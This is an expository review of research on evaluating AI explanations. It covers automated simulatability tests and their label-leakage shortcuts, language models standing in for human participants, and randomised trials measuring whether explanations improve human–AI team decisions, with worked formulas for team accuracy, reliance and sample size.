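Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) designed *ConSim*, an automated test for concept-based explanations, which describe what goes on inside a classifier using concepts that people can recognise. For a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, an explanation might show that a concept covering "teeth" and "dentistry" counts towards "dentist". In the fullest version of the test, the simulator studies 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and the explanations, then predicts the outputs on 20 new texts. The classifier is right on half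 of the 40 texts.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated and extended these experiments on six datasets, with four language models as simulators. They added two kinds of explanation, highlighted words and written reasons. With three of the simulators, explanations produced small gains. With the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, this pattern reversed. The researchers suspected that the simulators were mostly classifying the texts for themselves.

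Simulators that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes already matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. They had seen no explanations and none of the classifier's outputs. A simulator that always gave the true class would match on 50% of the texts, since the classifier was wrong on the other half. To reach 70%, it must also make the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts that the classifier got wrong:

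0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

Presumably the same texts confuse both, as with the sarcastic reviews in the previous section.

Adding examples and explanations left most of the simulators' predictions unchanged. On IMDB film reviews, simulators gave the true class almost every time, with or without them. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference either. One method's explanation for "dentist" listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class, while another's listed "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Instructing the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they would have chosen a different class, generally lowered their scores.

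Explanations helped most when the simulators had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, in online comments. Without explanations, the simulators did worse on this task than on others, so they had more room to improve.

ConSim addresses this by hiding the class names. The simulator is given "Class_0" and "Class_1" in place of "surgeon" and "dentist", so it can't answer from prior knowledge until it has worked out which label is which profession. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Their classes-as-concepts baseline explains each class only by its real name. It links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" but gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. With the names hidden, this baseline beat every real explanation method.

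Banning the class names from explanations wouldn't stop explanations from revealing them, because "teeth" identifies a dentist almost as well as "dentist" does. Any decent explanation of how a classifier recognises dentists will probably mention teeth, so the experimenter can't remove such clues without removing the content. Showing the simulator the class names can make a good explanation score close to zero, because the simulator hardly needs it, while hiding them can give the highest score to an explanation that contains no information about the classifier.

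Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include more of the cases that the model gets wrong.
- Add a baseline that only leaks the label, such as classes-as-concepts, and distrust any ranking that it wins.
- Use several simulators, report each one's results separately, and favour the more capable ones.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples to get stable scores, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
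- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. Stronger models are also better at doing the task unaided, so the last recommendation becomes harder to follow as models improve.

### Whether model simulators behave like people

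Researchers were replacing people with software before language models became the usual choice. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, which train a new machine-learning model, the agent, for each kind of explanation. The researcher collects cases, each with an explanation and the correct answer to the question users would face, such as "What will the model predict?" or "Does the training data contain an error?" The agent trains on some of these cases, and its accuracy on the rest shows how much useful information the explanations contain.

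When agents did much better with one explanation than with another, people did too. But a SimEval can only show that the information is in the explanation. People may fail to extract it, or may misread it because of cognitive biases, which the agents don't have. The researchers intended SimEvals for choosing which explanations to show people, and warned against drawing conclusions from small differences.

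Studies that compare language models with people prediction by prediction have mixed results. Chen, Zhong and colleagues measured agreement on yes/no questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, 0.50 between people, and 0.34 between the older GPT-3 and people. In Hong and Roth's yes/no study, however, a language model and the participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, when coin flips would match 50% of the time. The difference may come from the instructions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues asked what the explanation implied, while Hong and Roth asked what the model being explained would answer, which leaves more room for guesswork.

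Hase and colleagues compared the predictions of their simulator, a much smaller language model called T5, with their own on 600 cases. The two sets of predictions agreed fairly well on which explanations leaked, with a rank correlation of 0.53, but less well on which ones helped, where the correlation was only 0.29. The explanation corrected T5's prediction in 159 cases, but corrected the human's in only 50 of those. In most of the others it made no difference to the human, often because the human could predict the output from the input alone.

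An evaluator usually wants to know which explanation is best, so a simulator only needs to rank the explanations correctly. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They replaced the participants in adapted versions of five earlier experiments with 14 language models that can also read images, then compared the models' rankings with the human ones.

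They also worked out when a ranking should survive. Let h be people's average score with an explanation and ε the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. The model will put explanations A and B in the same order as people if

|ε_A − ε_B| < |h_A − h_B|

A language model that is 10 points more accurate than people with every explanation still ranks the explanations correctly, because the error is the same for each. If the error varies between explanations, it can reverse their order, and this happens more easily when the true difference between them is small. Collecting more responses from the model doesn't fix this, since it only estimates the model's own ranking more precisely.

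One of the five experiments studied reliance, and measured participants' decisions instead of their predictions of the model. Participants judged people's incomes from census data. They were most accurate with an AI's advice and two similar examples, less accurate with no advice, and least accurate when the advice came with highlighted features. The rankings from all 14 language models correlated positively with this order, and the average correlation was 0.67.

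A correlation of 0.5 or more is weak evidence of agreement here, because half of all possible orders of three conditions without ties reach it. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring conditions. Such a swap could lead an evaluator to conclude that giving no advice was best, or that highlighting helped. Only four models reproduced the human order exactly, and the 95% interval extended below zero for six models. No condition offered the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the advice.

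A second version of the reliance experiment used biographies, one of the kinds of text on which Poché and colleagues found the shortcuts. The language models did so well without advice that explanations could add little, and Kenny and colleagues left this version out of their main results. Success on one task also didn't carry over to others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both matched the human order in the income experiment, but had correlations of −0.5 in an experiment on using explanations to improve a model. Kenny and colleagues recommend using surrogates in addition to tests with people, for example to shortlist explanations for a pilot study.

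An automated simulation score is a proxy for how well people would predict the model, which is itself a proxy for how well they would decide with its advice. Suppose that automated scores had a correlation of 0.5 with human simulation scores, and that human simulation scores had a correlation of 0.5 with team accuracy. If the automated scores carried no other information about team accuracy, their correlation with it would be only 0.25.

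## How to test whether an explanation improves a team's decisions

The direct way to test whether explanations improve decisions is a randomised trial in which people do the decision task, some with explanations and some without.

### The arms of a trial

To test explanations for the bank's model, a researcher could randomly assign loan officers to four groups, or arms. All four would judge the same past loans, and the bank already knows which were repaid. The first arm would work unaided, the second would see only the model's recommendation, the third would also see the model's confidence in it, and the fourth would see both plus an explanation. The model alone would be a fifth arm, which needs no participants because the researcher can score its recommendations on the same loans.

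| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Advice alone against person alone | Does the advice help? |
| Advice with explanation against advice alone | Does the explanation add anything to the advice? |
| Advice with explanation against advice with confidence | Does the explanation do more than a number that most models can supply? |
| Advice with explanation against the better of person alone and AI alone | Is there complementary performance? |

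If the explanation arm also displays the confidence, the third comparison shows whether the explanation is worth adding. Otherwise, it shows whether the explanation or the confidence works better.

Buçinca and colleagues compared people's decisions with no AI, with AI advice alone, and with AI advice plus an explanation. Without the advice-only condition, researchers would attribute any benefit of the advice itself to the explanation. The AI's accuracy also matters. In all eight earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues list, including the hotel-review experiment in the first section, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together.

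A test could also include a placebo arm, in which the explanations contain no information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, with a 95% interval from 3 to 10. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing any highlights at all, perhaps because they made people more willing to follow an AI that was far more accurate than they were.

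Matching the AI's answer doesn't prove that a person relied on it, so some researchers ask for the person's own answer before revealing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases in which the two differ and one of them is right:

| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | Correct reliance on the AI | Incorrect self-reliance |
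| First answer right, advice wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

This definition of overreliance is narrower than accepting wrong advice in general, because it covers only people who would otherwise have been right. Asking people for a first answer may also change how they treat the advice, since they have already committed to an answer, so a researcher should ask for one in every advice arm or in none.

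### Where team accuracy comes from

The first section's formula for team accuracy used the rates of underreliance and overreliance, but acceptance rates are easier to work with here. Let a be the AI's accuracy, which earlier formulas called p. From here on, p is the share of right advice that people accept, and q is the share of wrong advice that they accept. On a yes-or-no question, the team is correct when the person accepts right advice, which happens in a·p of all cases, or rejects wrong advice, which happens in (1 − a)·(1 − q) of them:

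T = a·p + (1 − a)·(1 − q)

To beat the AI alone, the team needs T > a. Subtracting a·p from both sides leaves:

(1 − a)·(1 − q) > a·(1 − p)

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which they replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. The loan officer in the first section beat a model that was 80% accurate because she corrected it in 8% of cases and replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong decision in only 4%.

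Dividing both sides shows how much harder this becomes as the AI improves:

(1 − q) / (1 − p) > a / (1 − a)

To be more accurate than an AI that is right 80% of the time, people who work with it must reject its wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject its right advice. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19.

The formula also shows why better team accuracy doesn't prove that people have become better at spotting errors. If an explanation changes p by Δp and q by Δq, then:

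change in T = a·Δp − (1 − a)·Δq

Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive, so that people's acceptance of right and wrong advice each rises by 10 percentage points. With an 80% accurate AI, team accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points. The same explanation would lower team accuracy if the AI were right less than half the time. Persuasion could also make a team more accurate than the 80% accurate AI. If officers went from accepting 85% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice to accepting 95% and 60%, team accuracy would rise from 78% to 84%, although they would be no better at telling right advice from wrong. A trial should therefore report p and q separately as well as T.

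With more than two options, a person who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer. If r is the share of these rejections that end in the right answer, the second term becomes (1 − a)·(1 − q)·r. An explanation could then help people reject wrong advice but still leave them unable to find the right answer.

### How many judgements a trial needs

The AI-wrong cases usually determine how large a trial must be, because they are scarce. Suppose officers reject 50% of wrong recommendations without explanations, and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a two-sided 5% significance test. The number of independent judgements needed in each arm is then:

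n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

All 167 judgements in each arm must be of cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI errs in a fifth of cases, each arm needs 167 / 0.2 = 835 trials.

Measuring only team accuracy would require even more trials. If officers accept 90% of correct advice in both arms, the improvement raises team accuracy from 82% to 85%. By the same formula, detecting that 3-point difference takes about 2,400 trials per arm.

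The calculation assumes that judgements are independent, but answers from the same officer tend to be similar. If each officer judges m AI-wrong cases, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same officer, the required number of officers is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if each officer judges 20 applications, four of them with wrong advice, and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.6 and each arm needs 67 officers instead of 42. Recruiting more officers helps more than giving each officer more applications.

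A researcher can't always estimate ρ from overall accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice on used-car prices and found almost no variation between participants in overall accuracy. But two people with the same overall accuracy may treat wrong advice very differently, since a person who accepts all advice does well when the AI is right and badly when it is wrong. The car listings varied a lot in difficulty. A hundred people judging the same eight AI errors can give a precise result for those eight, but the effect may differ for the AI's other errors.

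Including more AI errors than normal reduces the number of trials needed. If the AI is wrong in half the cases, 334 trials per arm provide the 167 judgements. The researcher can then put the measured p and q into the formula with the AI's real accuracy. This works only if p and q stay the same when errors are rarer, which is doubtful if participants learn after each case whether the AI was right.

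### When the AI is about as accurate as people

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment to give explanations a good chance of producing complementary performance. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks, and about 100 remained in each arm after screening.

In two of the tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews, of beers or books, were positive or negative. The AI, a fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa, was right on 84% of the reviews. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. The third task was 20 reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. On the reviews, they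 earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, which they couldn't do by always following the AI.

One arm had no AI, and another showed the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining arms showed both, along with an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or phrases picked out by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument based on a preparation book. Some arms explained only the recommended answer, while others explained the AI's top two answers. An "adaptive" arm explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

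In every arm with AI advice, people outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people on every task. On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for unaided people. People who also saw highlighted words scored 88%, and no kind of explanation significantly improved on showing just the recommendation and confidence on any task. Explanations by the researchers did no better than those by LIME, so poor explanation quality doesn't seem to fully account for the lack of improvement.

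Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, it also made them less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, it improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on book reviews by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught participants to be careful.

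The adaptive explanations made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy, because they also had to find the right answer after rejecting the advice, and to notice errors that the AI made with high confidence. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researchers' adaptive explanations still found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

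A non-significant result can mean that a trial was too small, but that isn't the case for the reviews. Guo and colleagues estimated the effect of each kind of explanation for each set of reviews, and none of the eight 95% intervals extends above a gain of 2 points. Explaining both answers on beer reviews lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The evidence about cases where the AI was wrong is less general, since each set of 50 reviews contained only eight such cases.

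### How much an explanation could have helped

An explanation may fail because people use it badly, or because there was little left for it to improve. To separate these possibilities, Guo and colleagues compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how every piece of information relates to the right answer and always chooses the best action. They define three values:

theoretical value = R(case) − R(nothing)

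human-complementary value = R(case) − R(human decision)

behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who has the information in brackets. If the brackets are empty, they know only how common each outcome is. B is the average score of real people in a randomised trial.

Suppose 70% of applicants would repay, so approving everyone is right 70% of the time. If perfect use of the application files would be right 90% of the time, the theoretical value is 20 points. Suppose also that someone who saw only the decisions officers made with advice but without explanations could be right at most 84% of the time. The human-complementary value is then 6 points, the difference between 84% and 90%. If explanations then raise the officers' accuracy from 84% to 86%, the behavioural value is 2 points, a third of the 6 available.

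The theoretical value doesn't depend on the explanation, because an explanation in this framework is computed from the case and the model's output, and an ideal decision-maker who has both learns nothing new from it. Explanations can help only because real people don't extract all the information in the case. The theoretical value shows how much careful use of the case can achieve, and if it is close to zero, the task is a poor test of explanations.

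To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate how much each would add for an ideal decision-maker who already knew the human decision. For the beer and book reviews, the explanations would have added almost nothing, except for highlights of the recommended answer on book reviews. A researcher could have foreseen the disappointing result by first collecting decisions from a few people without explanations. In the hotel-review experiment, people were poor at spotting deception, and the genuine explanations supplied 26% to 39% of the useful information missing from people's decisions.

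These estimates are less certain for text and images than for simple tables. If every review is unique, an ideal decision-maker could seem perfect by memorising the answers, so the researcher has to group similar cases. The result then depends on how well the grouping preserves the relevant information. People may also know things that aren't in the file. Guo and colleagues check for this by testing whether adding human decisions improves predictions made from the file alone.

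### What the pooled evidence shows

Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of "370 studies" in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions. That meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), actually covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023.

Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences in performance in units of standard deviation (Hedges' g). Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23). Teams beat both when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when it was better (g = −0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

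Neither providing explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence made a significant difference. But this result comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so it is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigns explanations. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that addresses the question more directly. It found that AI assistance improved performance, but explanations brought no further improvement over showing the AI's predictions alone.

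The average may hide conditions in which explanations help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants received the correct answer after each case in only 10 of them.

| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | Team against the better of person and AI (g) | 95% interval |
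|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. They warn that the pattern is only a correlation, since none of the experiments varied feedback at random.

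This result is also hard to apply to explanations because Berger and colleagues measured whether teams beat both the human and the AI working alone, which a team can do without any help from the explanation. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their teams with explanations beat both, but so did the teams that saw only the AI's confidence. A trial that randomly assigned both explanations and feedback could settle whether the result applies to explanations.

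### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have tested written explanations, which language models can now produce for almost any task. In several trials, the explanations improved accuracy, but usually because people accepted more of the AI's advice.

Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The AI was right on 75% of the listings. The researchers varied whether participants saw the AI's explanations and whether they saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications.

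Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, which was statistically significant in the preregistered one-sided test. People accepted more correct advice but became no better at rejecting wrong advice. The separate assessments had a similar effect, except that the fall in rejections of wrong advice was also statistically significant. These assessments changed people's behaviour only when the two agreed, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases.

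Team accuracy was 61.8% with neither addition and 66.9% with both, so every group would have scored higher by always following the AI, which was 75% accurate. According to the formula, people can beat an AI of that accuracy only if they reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate they reject right advice. Even with both additions, they rejected 35.4% of wrong advice and 22.6% of right advice, a ratio of about 1.6.

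*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources. Each of the 308 participants got eight factual yes-or-no questions, with answers from a language model that was right on half of them. The table gives the acceptance rates from both trials. For Kim and colleagues, "accepted" means the participant's final answer matched the AI's.

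| Addition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 62.4% → 65.4% |
| Explanation, no sources (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% | 44.5% → 47.7% |
| Sources, no explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% → 73.4% | 78.2% → 68.2% | 44.5% → 52.6% |
| Sources added to an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 78.2% → 79.9% | 82.8% → 76.9% | 47.7% → 51.5% |

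Sources are the only addition in the table that improved both acceptance rates, even though people clicked on a source in only about a quarter of cases. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One of these said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures showing that about half do.

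Without explanations or sources, people gave the same answer as the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the AI's wrong answers were often the ones people would have given anyway. The absolute rates of agreement are therefore a poor measure of reliance here, but the differences between arms are still informative.

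Whether explanations or sources help a team more depends on how accurate the AI is. With an AI that is right half the time, sources alone gave a team accuracy of 52.6%, compared with 47.7% for explanations alone. If the same acceptance rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, explanations alone would give 72.1% and sources alone 69.2%. Explanations would do better above an AI accuracy of about 75%, because they led people to accept more of the AI's right advice, though also more of its wrong advice.

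*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment on screening entries to a competition for ideas on health equity. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 entries, either unaided, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and reasons. Both kinds of advice improved screening compared with no advice. Adding reasons made people follow the AI more often but did not improve screening further, and it may have led them to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

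*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for explanations. Students answered ten LSAT questions with advice from an AI that was right on six. Those who saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5%, compared with the AI's 60%. They accepted right advice and recovered from wrong advice more often than students who saw expert-written explanations or the AI's probabilities.

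The same kind of explanation did not help with visual puzzles in which people completed a pattern of shapes. Advice improved accuracy, but adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities did not significantly improve it further. In the revision of November 2026, Cohen and colleagues report that people recovered from the AI's errors most often when they saw probabilities, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). They suggest that people can check a verbal argument against a verbal question more easily than they can translate it into shapes, though the two studies also differed in their AI models and the quality of the explanations.

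Both studies had only about 20 people per arm, and each person saw four wrong recommendations, which gives about 80 judgements per arm on cases where the AI was wrong. Even if those judgements were all independent, a trial of this size could reliably detect a rise from 50% only if the rise was about 21 points or more. The puzzle study could therefore easily have missed a useful effect, and the size of the LSAT benefit is very uncertain. Bansal and colleagues had about five times as many people per arm and found no benefit from expert-written explanations on LSAT questions. Newer language models may write more helpful arguments than those experts did, but showing this would take a larger trial.

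## Whether simulation scores predict decision accuracy

Testing whether simulatability is a good proxy for team performance requires measuring both for the same explanations, and few studies have done so. Their results mostly count against the proxy, because making a model easier to predict did not lead to better decisions. But none of the studies compared more than four explanations, so a moderate link could have gone undetected.

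### Better predictions without better decisions

In the largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression model. This kind of model adds a fixed amount to the price for each feature of the apartment, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

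The researchers presented the model in four ways. It was either clear, showing these amounts, or a black box that gave only the predicted price, and it used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, which included the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Participants could see all eight facts about each apartment in every version, and the predicted prices were the same across versions for almost every apartment. Differences in participants' performance therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. Another group had no model.

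In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments, learning the actual price of each, and then judged 12 new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers could then calculate three errors:

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate of the price|

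price error = |actual price − person's own estimate of the price|

On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so it paid to deviate from it as little as possible.

People who saw the clear two-feature model had the lowest simulation error, as the researchers had predicted. They could more or less calculate its answer from the two amounts on the screen. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, and price errors did not meaningfully differ between the four presentations. Better use of the advice could have reduced those errors, because people with a model estimated ordinary prices better than people without one, but would have done better still by copying its predictions.

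The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in deviation of $50,000 between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. It could therefore have missed a smaller benefit, but the apartments were so expensive that the model's predictions were rounded to the nearest $100,000. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, had the same result.

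Since people can end up close to the model without relying on it, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 1,000 people. They collected estimates before and after people saw the model's prediction, and calculated:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the clear two-feature model as to the eight-feature black box by this measure too.

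*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) also tested understanding and decisions, but in separate experiments. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and received advice from a system on their insulin dose. Some saw rules, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose if it had been above 30. Others saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had proved correct.

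The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, which van der Waa and colleagues defined as knowing how it would behave in a new situation and why. People who saw rules were better at identifying the factor behind a piece of advice, but neither kind of explanation taught people to predict the system. Neither kind improved decisions either, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Because the explanations improved neither prediction nor decisions, this study is weaker evidence than the apartment experiments against using simulation scores as a proxy for decision accuracy.

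*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared three explanation styles in a two-part study with 274 people: highlighted features, similar examples, and both together. Explanations that included examples appeared to make the AI's predictions more interpretable, yet people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. None of the styles improved reliance compared with advice given without an explanation. Interpretability is a looser idea than simulatability, so this result is only indirect evidence about whether simulation scores predict decision accuracy.

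### Transparent models that are hard to simulate

The apartment experiments also showed that seeing the model's internals made people worse at correcting a large mistake. This does not show that understanding a model is harmful.

The last two apartments in the first two experiments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Both had one bedroom, but one was a real apartment with two bathrooms and the other was invented and had three. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both far too high. In both experiments, people with clear models stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment than people with black boxes. They also made larger errors on the price of the two-bathroom apartment, which people without any model estimated best.

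But these comparisons pooled the two clear models, which were at opposite ends of the simulatability scale. The eight-feature clear model was the hardest of the four to simulate, probably because it showed people too many numbers.

| Presentation | Ease of simulation | Price error on ordinary apartments | Correction of the large mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | Easiest | Similar to the black boxes | Less than with black boxes |
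| Clear, eight features | Hardest | Highest | Less than with black boxes |
| Black box, two or eight features | In between | Similar to the clear two-feature model | More than with clear models |

Displaying the model's internals made the model easier to simulate when it had two features and harder when it had eight. The failure to correct mistakes was associated with displaying the internals in general, not just when this made the model easier to simulate, so the experiments don't show that being able to simulate a model causes that failure.

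Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. People looking at a screen full of coefficients might fail to notice that an apartment was odd, or people might anchor on their guess of the model's prediction, which was still on the screen when they estimated the price. People shown a black-box model had guessed too low a prediction for the odd apartments, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. These low guesses may have pulled their own price estimates down towards a sensible price.

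In the third experiment, participants estimated all 12 prices before they had heard of the model. When they revised their estimates, those shown a clear model corrected its mistakes about as well as those shown a black box. Making their own estimates first may have led them to notice the odd layouts. But this experiment also had a shorter training phase and no simulation questions, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first or later, so it's hard to be sure which change mattered.

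The fourth experiment tested the first suspicion directly. All 800 participants used a two-feature model without having to guess its predictions, and half saw a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with clear models again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people with black boxes did, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, people corrected the model more, and the difference between clear models and black boxes was no longer significant. For the more extreme of the two odd apartments, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, some difference may have remained (p = 0.10).

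The message improved people's estimates even though it contained no information about how the model worked. An evaluator scoring it by simulation gain might well have discarded it.

A pilot for the third experiment hints at how simulatability itself might affect decisions. After getting to know the model on earlier apartments, people estimated the price of each new one before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the clear two-feature model gave initial estimates closer to its prediction. They had probably learned its price per bathroom and per square foot and begun to value apartments the same way. That would make their estimates more accurate for ordinary apartments but less accurate for unusual ones.

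### Equal simulation scores, different handling of errors

Researchers often cite the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that simulation tests do not predict decisions. One group predicted the AI's decisions about fat content, and another group made its own decisions. For half of the session, both groups saw explanations that showed four meals the AI classed as similar. For the other half, the explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong on 6 of the 24 meals.

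| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI, all cases | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI, AI-wrong cases | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding with advice, AI-right cases | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding with advice, AI-wrong cases | 63% | 48% |

The 183 people in the simulation task predicted the AI's answers equally well whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients. Each person made 12 predictions per explanation type, so if the predictions were independent, the experiment would rule out a difference of more than about 3 percentage points. In the decision task, 65 people saw explanations. When the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer much more often with similar meals than with ingredient lists. Simulation scores would therefore not have shown which explanation was better at exposing the AI's errors.

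That is a real failure of the proxy, but a narrow one, because overall decision accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types either. The figures in the table imply about 74% for similar meals and 73% for ingredient lists:

similar meals: 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% ≈ 74%

ingredient lists: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% ≈ 73%

The two types of explanation tied on both simulation accuracy and team accuracy, the simplest measures to compare. The difference in cases where the AI was wrong also rests on three questions per person for each type of explanation. On average, people got 1.9 of the three right when shown similar meals and 1.4 when shown ingredient lists. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

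Besides asking a different question from the decision task, the simulation task displayed the true fat content of each meal, because the researchers wanted to test people's understanding of the AI and not their knowledge of nutrition. Participants who always predicted that the AI would be right would therefore have scored 75%, the AI's accuracy, compared with the 64% that people achieved. In the decision task, people had to judge the fat content themselves, so the extra information may explain some of the contrast between the tasks.

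Also, no one predicted the AI's output without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either type of explanation produced a simulation gain. In the decision task, which did have this comparison, people were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with advice alone and 74% with advice and an explanation, though the first two groups had only 18 and 19 members.

The clearest reversal was in which AI people preferred. In the simulation task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals and 58% trusted it more. In the decision task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more, even though they caught fewer of its errors. When 11 more people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the AI that showed similar meals, as most people had in the simulation task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made them examine the explanations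 more closely.

Later citations tend to blur the difference between which explanations people prefer and how well people perform with them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites the meal experiments for the claim that simulation tasks may not predict performance in real decisions. The result it describes, however, is that people trusted different explanations in the two tasks. The survey is right to call for more research on the link, but the experiments give stronger evidence that simulation tasks can mislead evaluators about preferences than about overall accuracy.

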